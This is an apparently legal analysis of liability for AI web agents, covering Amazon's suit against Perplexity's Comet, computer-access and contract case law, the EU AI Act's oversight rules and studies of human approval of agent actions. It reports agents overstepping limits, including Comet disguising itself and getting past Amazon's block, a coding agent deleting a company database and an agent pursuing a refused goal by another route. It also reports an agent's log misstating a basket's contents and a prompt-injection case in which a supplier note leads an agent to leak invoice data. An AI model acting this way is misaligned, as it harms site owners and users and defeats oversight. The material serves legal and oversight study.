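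Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet broke both rules, because it worked inside customers' accounts and Amazon could not tell it from a human shopper. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser.

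PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's complaint. It alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it within 24 hours, and that Amazon then contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. Amazon sued on 4 November under the CFAA and the CDAFA, the federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop customers from using their own assistants so that it could keep showing them advertisements.

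### The March injunction and the cases behind it

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. Users of Perplexity's Comet had let it into their Amazon accounts, but she held that their permission did not necessarily amount to permission from Amazon, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. She paused the order for seven days, and the appeals court then suspended it until that court could rule, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

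Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the closest earlier case. Power ran a website where people could see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it asked users for permission to promote the site through their Facebook accounts, and messages went out to their friends. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power continued from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power might reasonably have relied on its users' permission at first, but not after Facebook's letter. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, whom the bank can turn away even though the friend gave permission.

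The same court said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. An operator that has only overlooked a clause is therefore in a much better position than one that has ignored a letter.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does so only by entering an area of the computer that is off limits to them. A bad motive for entering a permitted area is not enough. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put an area off limits, or whether a rule in a contract can too.

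That gap matters to the travel agency because the portal's software let it open the walking club's booking, and only the written terms prohibited it from changing the booking. If only technical barriers count as gates, the gate was open to the agency.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the company hiQ collected information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in, and LinkedIn sent it a letter like Facebook's. The Ninth Circuit concluded that copying such pages is probably not access "without authorization", since nobody needs permission to view them. An agent that only reads a hotel's public price list is therefore unlikely to break the CFAA, even if the hotel objects. Under *Power Ventures*, the site owner has much more control once the agent logs in.

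### The appeal: who "accesses" the shop?

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Rijo reports that Amazon had shown enough loss, but the judges thought Amazon would probably fail on the access requirement.

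The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Between the user and Perplexity, the court decided that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser made the requests to Amazon while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and returned instructions. The court drew on *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) for this account of the system. EFF, a digital-rights group, had filed the brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

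At the hearing in June, another judge, Eric Tung, had suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. The court did not choose between the analogies in its opinion.

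The court also worried that, on Amazon's reading of the CFAA, Amazon's customers might have committed a crime by using an AI-assisted browser. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for civil claims, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The claim under California's CDAFA, on which pending suits against OpenAI also rely, failed for the same reason as the federal one. The CDAFA defines access more broadly, but it still applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

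According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), *Power Ventures* did not prevent this result because the judges in that case assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook's servers, and the dispute was about authorisation. The August panel ruled only on access, so it did not decide whether a customer's permission can override a site's refusal. On that question, *Power Ventures* is still binding in the Ninth Circuit, and the site's refusal prevails.

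The opinion is deliberately narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which includes negligence. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray think the result might be different for an agent that is more autonomous or that contacts a site from the developer's own servers.

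The reasoning is weakest where it depends on the route the data takes. If Perplexity moved the browser from the customer's laptop to its own data centre, Amazon would receive the same clicks and the customer would get the same product, but Perplexity might then be the one accessing the shop. The court's defenders can answer that the CFAA is about entering computers, so it has to matter whose machine enters. EFF calls the result right both legally and technically. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, is less sure and expects courts to examine exactly what each provider does for its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

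### Why the ruling gives operators little protection

Perplexity won because Comet's users, rather than Perplexity itself, were accessing Amazon. In the booking example, the travel agency is in the users' position, because it holds the portal login and runs the agent for its own business. The ruling may help the company that built the agent, but it leaves the travel agency as the obvious defendant. Goldman raises the same problem for Comet's users, asking whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against them.

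A hacking claim against the travel agency would still be hard to win. The agency had a valid login, and nobody had told it to stay away. The CFAA also requires intentional access and is aimed at intruders, so it fits a mistaken cancellation poorly. The claim would be stronger if the portal company had told the agency in May to stop using AI agents and the agency had carried on.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (quoted in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to Judge Chesney's court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*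 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, a personal AI agent Meta had launched earlier that month. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* that each copy of Muse runs on Meta's infrastructure in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, it is harder for Meta than for Perplexity to argue that only the customer accesses the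 shop.

### What else can a site claim?

Constantin observes that Amazon's latest moves rely on contract more than on hacking law. Amazon notified Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon's contract is therefore with its customers. To use it against Meta or Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that that company had accepted the terms itself, perhaps by opening an account, or had knowingly induced customers to break them.

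The portal company in the booking example would have an easier claim, because it does not have to prove carelessness. The travel agency accepted the portal's terms when it opened its account, and one of those terms limits the agency to its own clients' bookings. The portal company can recover the loss caused by the breach, which may include any compensation it has to pay the hotel, and it can close the agency's account.

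Although hiQ had won the argument about hacking, it too finally lost on contract. Ropes & Gray note that when the case went back to the trial court, the judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Both sides then agreed to a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent ban on the conduct.

Goldman points out that if such terms were easy to enforce, ordinary people would have to research whether they have permission to visit every service they use, and could face serious legal claims without realising it. He also accepts that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and that site owners need some power to keep hostile traffic out.

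A site's owner can also sue for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over about two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to block him. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that this was not trespass, because the messages had not damaged Intel's computers or interfered with how they worked. The time employees spent reading them did not count as harm to the computers.

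In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), by contrast, heavy traffic led a federal judge in California to stop a price-comparison service whose software was visiting eBay about 100,000 times a day. He reasoned that if others did the same, the combined load could slow the site. An operator that sends hundreds of agents to check for cancelled rooms every few seconds runs a similar risk. The travel agency's single cancellation put no strain on the portal, and the hotel does not own the portal's servers, so neither the portal nor the hotel can rely on this tort.

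### Why a working password is not permission

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company that had not asked it to delete anything. The agent had working access, so the system carried out its command. A computer system checks whether a password or access key is valid and which commands it allows, but usually cannot check what the person who issued it wanted done with it.

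People are often given more access than they are allowed to use. A hotel cleaner's key opens every room on the corridor, but the cleaner knows not to go through the guests' suitcases. An agent may treat any command that works as permitted, especially when it is looking for a way around an obstacle. The operator therefore can't assume that the agent will respect an unstated limit.

English criminal law draws the same distinction. In *R v Bow Street Magistrates, ex parte Allison* (1999), an American Express employee could technically open any customer's account but had permission to open only those assigned to her. She opened others and passed on details that her associates used for fraud. The House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind, so her access was unauthorised under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

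On that reasoning, the travel agency's permission to change the choir's booking did not cover the club's booking. That is stricter than American law after *Van Buren*, at least if only technical barriers count there. But the offence requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised, and nobody at the agency knew what the agent was about to do. The Act also gives victims no right to sue.

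### The limits an operator can build in

An operator can enforce many unspoken limits technically, most usefully by giving the agent a credential with narrow permissions. Many services support OAuth, which lets a user give software limited access without revealing a password. The user logs in directly with the service and approves specific permissions, such as reading a calendar but not changing it. The service then issues a token, a code that works only for those permissions and often expires. If an agent with read-only access tries to delete an event, the service will reject the request.

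Many smaller sites offer only a password that gives full access to the account. The operator can keep the password in a separate program and have the agent send its requests to that program. When the travel agency's agent asks to cancel a booking, the program looks for the booking number in the agency's client list and logs in to the portal only if it finds a match. The agent never holds the password, so it can't bypass the check. Meta uses a related design. Deutscher reports that a second agent, Sentinel, reviews Muse's purchases and other sensitive actions and keeps card numbers from Muse.

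Spending caps work best when they are set on the payment card. A bank will decline a payment above the card's limit, but an agent may not follow an instruction to spend no more than £200. Some banks issue virtual cards that work only once or with a single shop. A cap on payments doesn't stop an agent from promising to pay later, though. A low card limit would not have prevented Sebastian Heyneman's agent from accepting the Davos sponsorship. An operator that wants to control spending also has to control who can accept offers on its behalf.

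The operator can require a person to confirm an irreversible step before the agent takes it. The request should show the exact details of the action, such as the guest's name, the booking number and the cost, and the software should reject the approval if any of them change afterwards. An employee who was asked only to approve "cancel the choir's booking" would not have noticed that the agent was about to cancel the club's. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies this idea to shopping. The user digitally signs a particular basket and price, or signs limits in advance if they will be away, and the seller can check what the user agreed to.

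An agent that identifies itself gives the site owner a chance to decide whether to allow it. The traditional method is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each page request to name itself. The string is easy to fake, so some agents now add a digital signature that the site can verify. Operators have a reason to avoid both methods, because a site that can recognise an agent can also block it. Ropes & Gray report that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise its agent. An operator that hides its agent may keep access for longer, but it can no longer argue that it acted openly, and the site may be unable to tell the operator about mistakes.

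Permission also has to end when someone withdraws it. A user who stops using an agent should cancel its tokens, change any passwords it has seen and end its open sessions, because a browser that is already logged in may keep working. The user may also need to tell the businesses the agent dealt with, because in agency law a person can remain responsible for a former agent's deals with someone who reasonably believes the arrangement is continuing. A court might apply that rule to software by analogy. If the site withdraws permission, *Power Ventures* gives the operator good reason to stop. In that case, Power lost to Facebook because it switched to a new internet address instead of stopping.

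### When does a mistaken purchase bind the user?

Whether the user authorised a purchase is a separate question from whether they have to pay for it. The seller usually sees only an order from a customer's account with a working card, and cannot tell that the customer asked for something else.

Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. New York has its own statute instead. The UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. This definition fits a web agent. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. So if an agent clicks "I agree" on a website, the agent's operator can't escape the terms merely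 because nobody read them.

Section 14 removes one objection to the contract but does not cover cases where the agent misunderstood its user. When OpenAI's agent bought eggs without Geoffrey Fowler's approval, the grocery service received an ordinary order from his account. A court would probably hold a customer to such an order, since the customer connected the agent to the account and the seller had no reason to doubt the order. The customer might then have a complaint against the company that supplied the agent.

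Section 10 of the UETA lets people cancel the effect of some mistakes, but it was written for mistakes people make when dealing with machines. Suppose a traveller types 11 rooms instead of 1 on a hotel's automated booking page. The traveller can cancel the effect of the error if the page gave no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also tell the hotel promptly, not have benefited from anything they received, and follow the hotel's reasonable instructions for returning it.

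The section fits less well if the traveller's own agent typed 11. It covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with the other side's program, and a court might say that the individual made no error. It also protects only human beings, so a company whose agent orders too much stock can't use it. Finally, most booking pages require confirmation before payment, and if the agent clicked through that page, the hotel can reply that it offered a chance to correct the mistake.

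Outside section 10, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the result depends mostly on what the other side knew. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant the same price per skin, which cut the price to about a third of what they intended. The English court refused to enforce the contract because the buyer must have realised the error. American law is somewhat more generous, and courts can release a party if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

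In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied these rules to contracts that nobody had read. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine's staff stopped the exchange from receiving outside market prices. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had chosen in case data ran short, and sold ether to other customers' accounts for about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

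Quoine argued that the buyers had made an obvious mistake. A program can't know that the other side is mistaken, so the court looked at what its programmer had known, from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2, and did not expect anyone to trade at it by mistake. The court held, by four judges to one, that the contracts were binding and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

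The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. The programmer's knowledge was a sensible guide because he had written the price into the program. An agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, and its operator may not have thought about price at all. A court that followed *Quoine* would probably look at what the operator knew when it set the agent's task and limits. A hotel's agent could then accept £12,000 for a £120 room, and the hotel might keep the money because no employee had noticed the extra zeros. Lord Mance's approach suits agents better because it would avoid that result.

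A consumer may have a simpler remedy. In the UK, people can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

The walking club can keep its contract with the hotel without relying on any of these rules. It never asked the travel agency to act for it and did nothing to make the hotel think it had. A stranger cannot cancel the club's contract, even through the proper portal, unless the club agreed to terms that allow it.

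### Senator Warner's bill

Much of this law comes from disputes about people with borrowed keys and programs with fixed prices. The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill from US Senator Mark Warner, would address agents directly, with rules on delegation, identity and registration.

Each of these subjects corresponds to a problem in the cases above. Delegation means the user gives a power to the agent, and clear rules about it could help courts decide what a loose instruction covered without guessing. Identity rules relate to Amazon's complaint that it couldn't tell Comet from a human shopper. Registration could help a victim find out who runs an agent, which was the first obstacle for the software maintainer attacked by MJ Rathbun, an agent run anonymously.

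None of this would necessarily answer the question in *Power Ventures*, because a website's owner may still object to a registered agent with a signed instruction from its user. Legislators would have to decide whether the site may refuse the agent, and whether a large shop may refuse its competitors' agents while allowing its own. The bill imposes no legal duties until Congress passes it.

### Does missing permission prove carelessness?

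An agent can break a site's rules without anyone being careless towards the person it harms. Suppose a portal's terms require agents to identify themselves, and the travel agency's agent doesn't. If it then cancels the correct booking, nobody is harmed. If it cancels the wrong one, the hotel would have to show that obeying the rule would have prevented the loss in order to link the two, perhaps because the portal would have blocked the agent.

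Even then, a court may consider the rule's purpose. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical licence treated a patient, who became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not in itself evidence of negligence, because the patient still had to show that the treatment was unskilful. The legislature later changed that result for unlicensed medical practice, but the reasoning also applies to a rule that keeps agents out for commercial reasons. If Amazon bans an agent for skipping advertisements, the ban is weak evidence that the agent is dangerous to strangers.

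The rule that each agency may change only its own clients' bookings is much better evidence, because it exists to prevent exactly the kind of accident that happened. It also gave the travel agency notice that its login could reach other people's bookings, and it suggests an easy precaution, checking each booking against the client list. The agency would find it hard to argue that no reasonable operator would have thought of the danger.

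An ignored warning would be even stronger evidence. If an operator receives a complaint about wrong cancellations and then disguises its agent to get past a block, it has shown that it knew about the problem and chose to continue. In some American states, courts can also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for sufficiently reckless conduct.

Permission is not a complete defence either. Consent from the portal or the choir would not count as consent from the club. Even if the portal had expressly allowed agencies to edit any booking, letting an agent do so without checking whose rooms they were would still have been careless.

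Even if the hotel proves carelessness, it still faces its earlier difficulty, because a breach of the portal's terms does not create a duty of care for purely financial loss. In England, the hotel may do better to rely on the terms themselves. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, someone outside a contract can enforce a term meant to benefit them if the contract identifies them by name or as a member of a class, such as "hotels listed on this portal". The rule about clients' bookings arguably benefits the listed hotels. The hotel could then claim its £1,440 from the travel agency without proving negligence, unless the portal's terms exclude the Act, as many standard terms do.

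## How much human supervision is expected?

An operator does not have to approve everything its agent does, but it probably can't satisfy a court by having someone click "approve" without reading. No court appears to have decided how closely an operator must supervise a web agent. In recent experiments, people who checked an agent's work often missed its mistakes, and in the largest experiment they missed most of the dangerous ones. How useful a supervisor is depends on what they can see, how much time they have, and how often the agent interrupts them.

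### Four ways to supervise an agent

An operator can have a person approve every action before the agent takes it. In the booking example, that person could in principle have stopped the click that cancelled the walking club's rooms. But a single step often tells the approver little. For example, a request to press "Confirm" on a booking portal does not show whose rooms would be affected unless the operator's software adds that detail. The agent may also ask hundreds of times a day, and people who get that many requests tend to stop reading them.

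Operators can instead ask for approval only when an action is risky. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which software blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The reviewer has fewer requests to read, but never sees an action that the software has wrongly classed as low-risk. If the travel agency's software had classed cancellations as low-risk because clients ask for them every day, nobody would have reviewed this one.

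*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products ask for a single approval of the agent's whole plan. A person can catch a bad plan this way, but the plan to cancel the choir's ten rooms was good, and the agent went wrong in carrying it out.

A person can also watch the agent live and take over when something looks wrong. An attentive clerk might have noticed the club's name on the screen. But watching takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and some agents act too fast for anyone to react, such as the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

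Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can't prevent a harmful action, but it can limit the loss. If someone at the travel agency had compared that day's cancellations with the clients' emails, the hotel might have restored the club's rooms before it rented four of them to other guests. But a review does little for a person whose medical letter the agent has already sent to a stranger.

Even a careful reviewer can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has allowed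 the agent to email the auditor and the file has an ordinary name.

Refusing an agent's request may not stop it from pursuing the same goal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A reviewer who rejects one way of cancelling a booking therefore needs a way to tell the agent to leave the booking alone, or to stop the agent altogether.

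### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has unusually detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 14 applies to providers, who develop such systems or put them on the market. A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

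- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's term for operators. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If deployers have reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

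Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on what the operator uses it for. The Act's Annex III lists uses such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, marking students and deciding who receives public benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks in the Annex III areas are exempt, unless they profile people. Both articles would normally apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but not to one that cancels hotel rooms.

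Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers and deployers now have until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. A separate duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

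In a negligence claim in England or the United States, a claimant could still cite the two articles as evidence that lawmakers knew about automation bias and thought operators could do something about it. But the travel agency has a good answer, which is that lawmakers chose not to impose these rules on ordinary booking software and delayed them even for riskier uses, partly to give standards bodies time to explain how to comply.

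The claimant has a better argument if the operator says that its main safeguard was a human supervisor. In that case, Article 26 is a sensible description of what the supervisor needs. The operator would struggle to explain why it relied on a clerk with no training and no authority to stop the agent.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its individual requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic infers that many users approve requests by reflex. The 97% figure can't prove this on its own, because most requests are probably safe. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

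Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to Anthropic usage data reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to intervening when something looks wrong, though some may just be changing a default setting they never liked.

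An operator shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as proof that its agent is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information to judge; some reports fall into both groups. Because every report involves harm, these figures don't show how often approval fails overall.

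### How many mistakes do supervisors catch?

Anthropic ran the largest experiment, with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

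An automated check, in which a separate AI system reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and missed only six that they caught, so adding human approval would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. The company published these results to support making the automated check its default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but the gap is still very large.

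People without a technical background did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants, who blocked 53.9%.

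A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. That left most decisions for later, when they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. In total, this group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They felt no less in control than the other two groups, so a supervisor's sense of control is poor evidence of protection. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

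Better information helps people supervise agents. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make a total of 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. They divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
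| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last version may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests and took about twice as long as reviewers who saw only a short description.

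Supervisors also find it hard to tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the automatic tests did not catch the fault, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it and rated their confidence, they chose four or five out of five. Skilled programmers caught more faults than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

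A visible failure made participants more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed another task correctly in between. The second group is very small, so the exact drop is uncertain, but an operator shouldn't assume that one bad incident will keep its staff alert for long.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a web agent that lets people edit its plan, watch its browser, take over and approve irreversible actions. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for three set tasks. Even with these controls, 16 of the 31 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In one, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as in the basket, and the participant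 believed it, although the basket held only two.

The researchers then had another 12 people test a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

The catch rates in these studies vary widely, probably in part because the studies differed in how often something was wrong. Half of the requests in Hossain's study were harmful, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's, so reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A clerk who supervises a fairly reliable agent is more like Anthropic's testers, because almost every request the clerk sees will be correct.

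### When approval catches little

An approval step that misses most errors may not be worth its cost. In the earlier example, checks that cost $500 caught 80% of errors and avoided $4,800 in losses. If they caught errors at Anthropic's average rate of 13.6%, they would avoid only $816. At the 5% rate for tired reviewers, they would avoid $300, less than the $500 they cost.

These figures help an operator defend having no approval step only if it had nothing better available. In the booking example, software could have compared the booking number with the agency's client list at almost no cost, and a clerk who saw the guest's name beside the client's name would probably have caught more errors than one who saw only a "Confirm" button. An operator that defends itself by calling human review useless also has trouble explaining why it relied on it elsewhere.

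Low catch rates affect causation too, because the hotel has to show that proper supervision would probably have prevented the cancellation. The travel agency might reply that its clerk would have approved the request anyway, but under English law a defendant can't escape liability by saying that it would have been careless in some other way. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties, and the hospital argued that she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted this defence only because leaving the tube out would not itself have been negligent.

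The court would therefore ask how a reasonably careful clerk would have responded to a reasonably clear request. The hotel has a good case if the screen should have shown the club's name. A claim based only on the missing approval would probably fail if the harm came from a chain of steps that even an attentive reviewer would probably have missed, as in the invoice example.

### Benavides v. Tesla: sharing the blame with the maker

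A Florida jury has already divided responsibility for a crash between an inattentive driver and Tesla, which made the automated system he was supposed to supervise. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

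In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict wrongly expands product liability. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse it, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

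The verdict is a useful example of how a jury may assign blame. Tesla could not shift all of the blame to McGee by saying that he should have been watching, and Tesla's share did not excuse him. The verdict is not a precedent for operators of web agents. The case concerned physical injury and the duties of a product's maker, and McGee was driving the car himself.

An operator is usually closer to McGee's position than to Tesla's. Suppose the travel agency's clerk approved the cancellation without reading it, on a screen that hid the guest's name. If the clerk owed the hotel a duty of care, the agency would normally be liable for the clerk's carelessness, and it might ask the court to assign part of the blame to the company that designed the screen. Under Florida's rules, each defendant generally pays only its own share. In England, the hotel could recover its whole loss from either company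 if both were liable for it, and the two companies would then divide the cost between themselves.

### Can people supervise an agent that works faster than they do?

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that methods for controlling human agents will work on software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you can't see everything they do. The usual solutions are to reward agents for good work, monitor them, and punish or dismiss those who misbehave.

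Rewards and punishments work only if the agent cares about them. A clerk may work carefully to earn a bonus or keep a job, but software does not by default value money or fear dismissal. Rewards may also address the wrong problem, because human agents often cause harm by putting their own interests first, while AI agents often cause it by not being good enough at the task. Giving software interests of its own could make things worse by giving it a reason to favour itself over its user.

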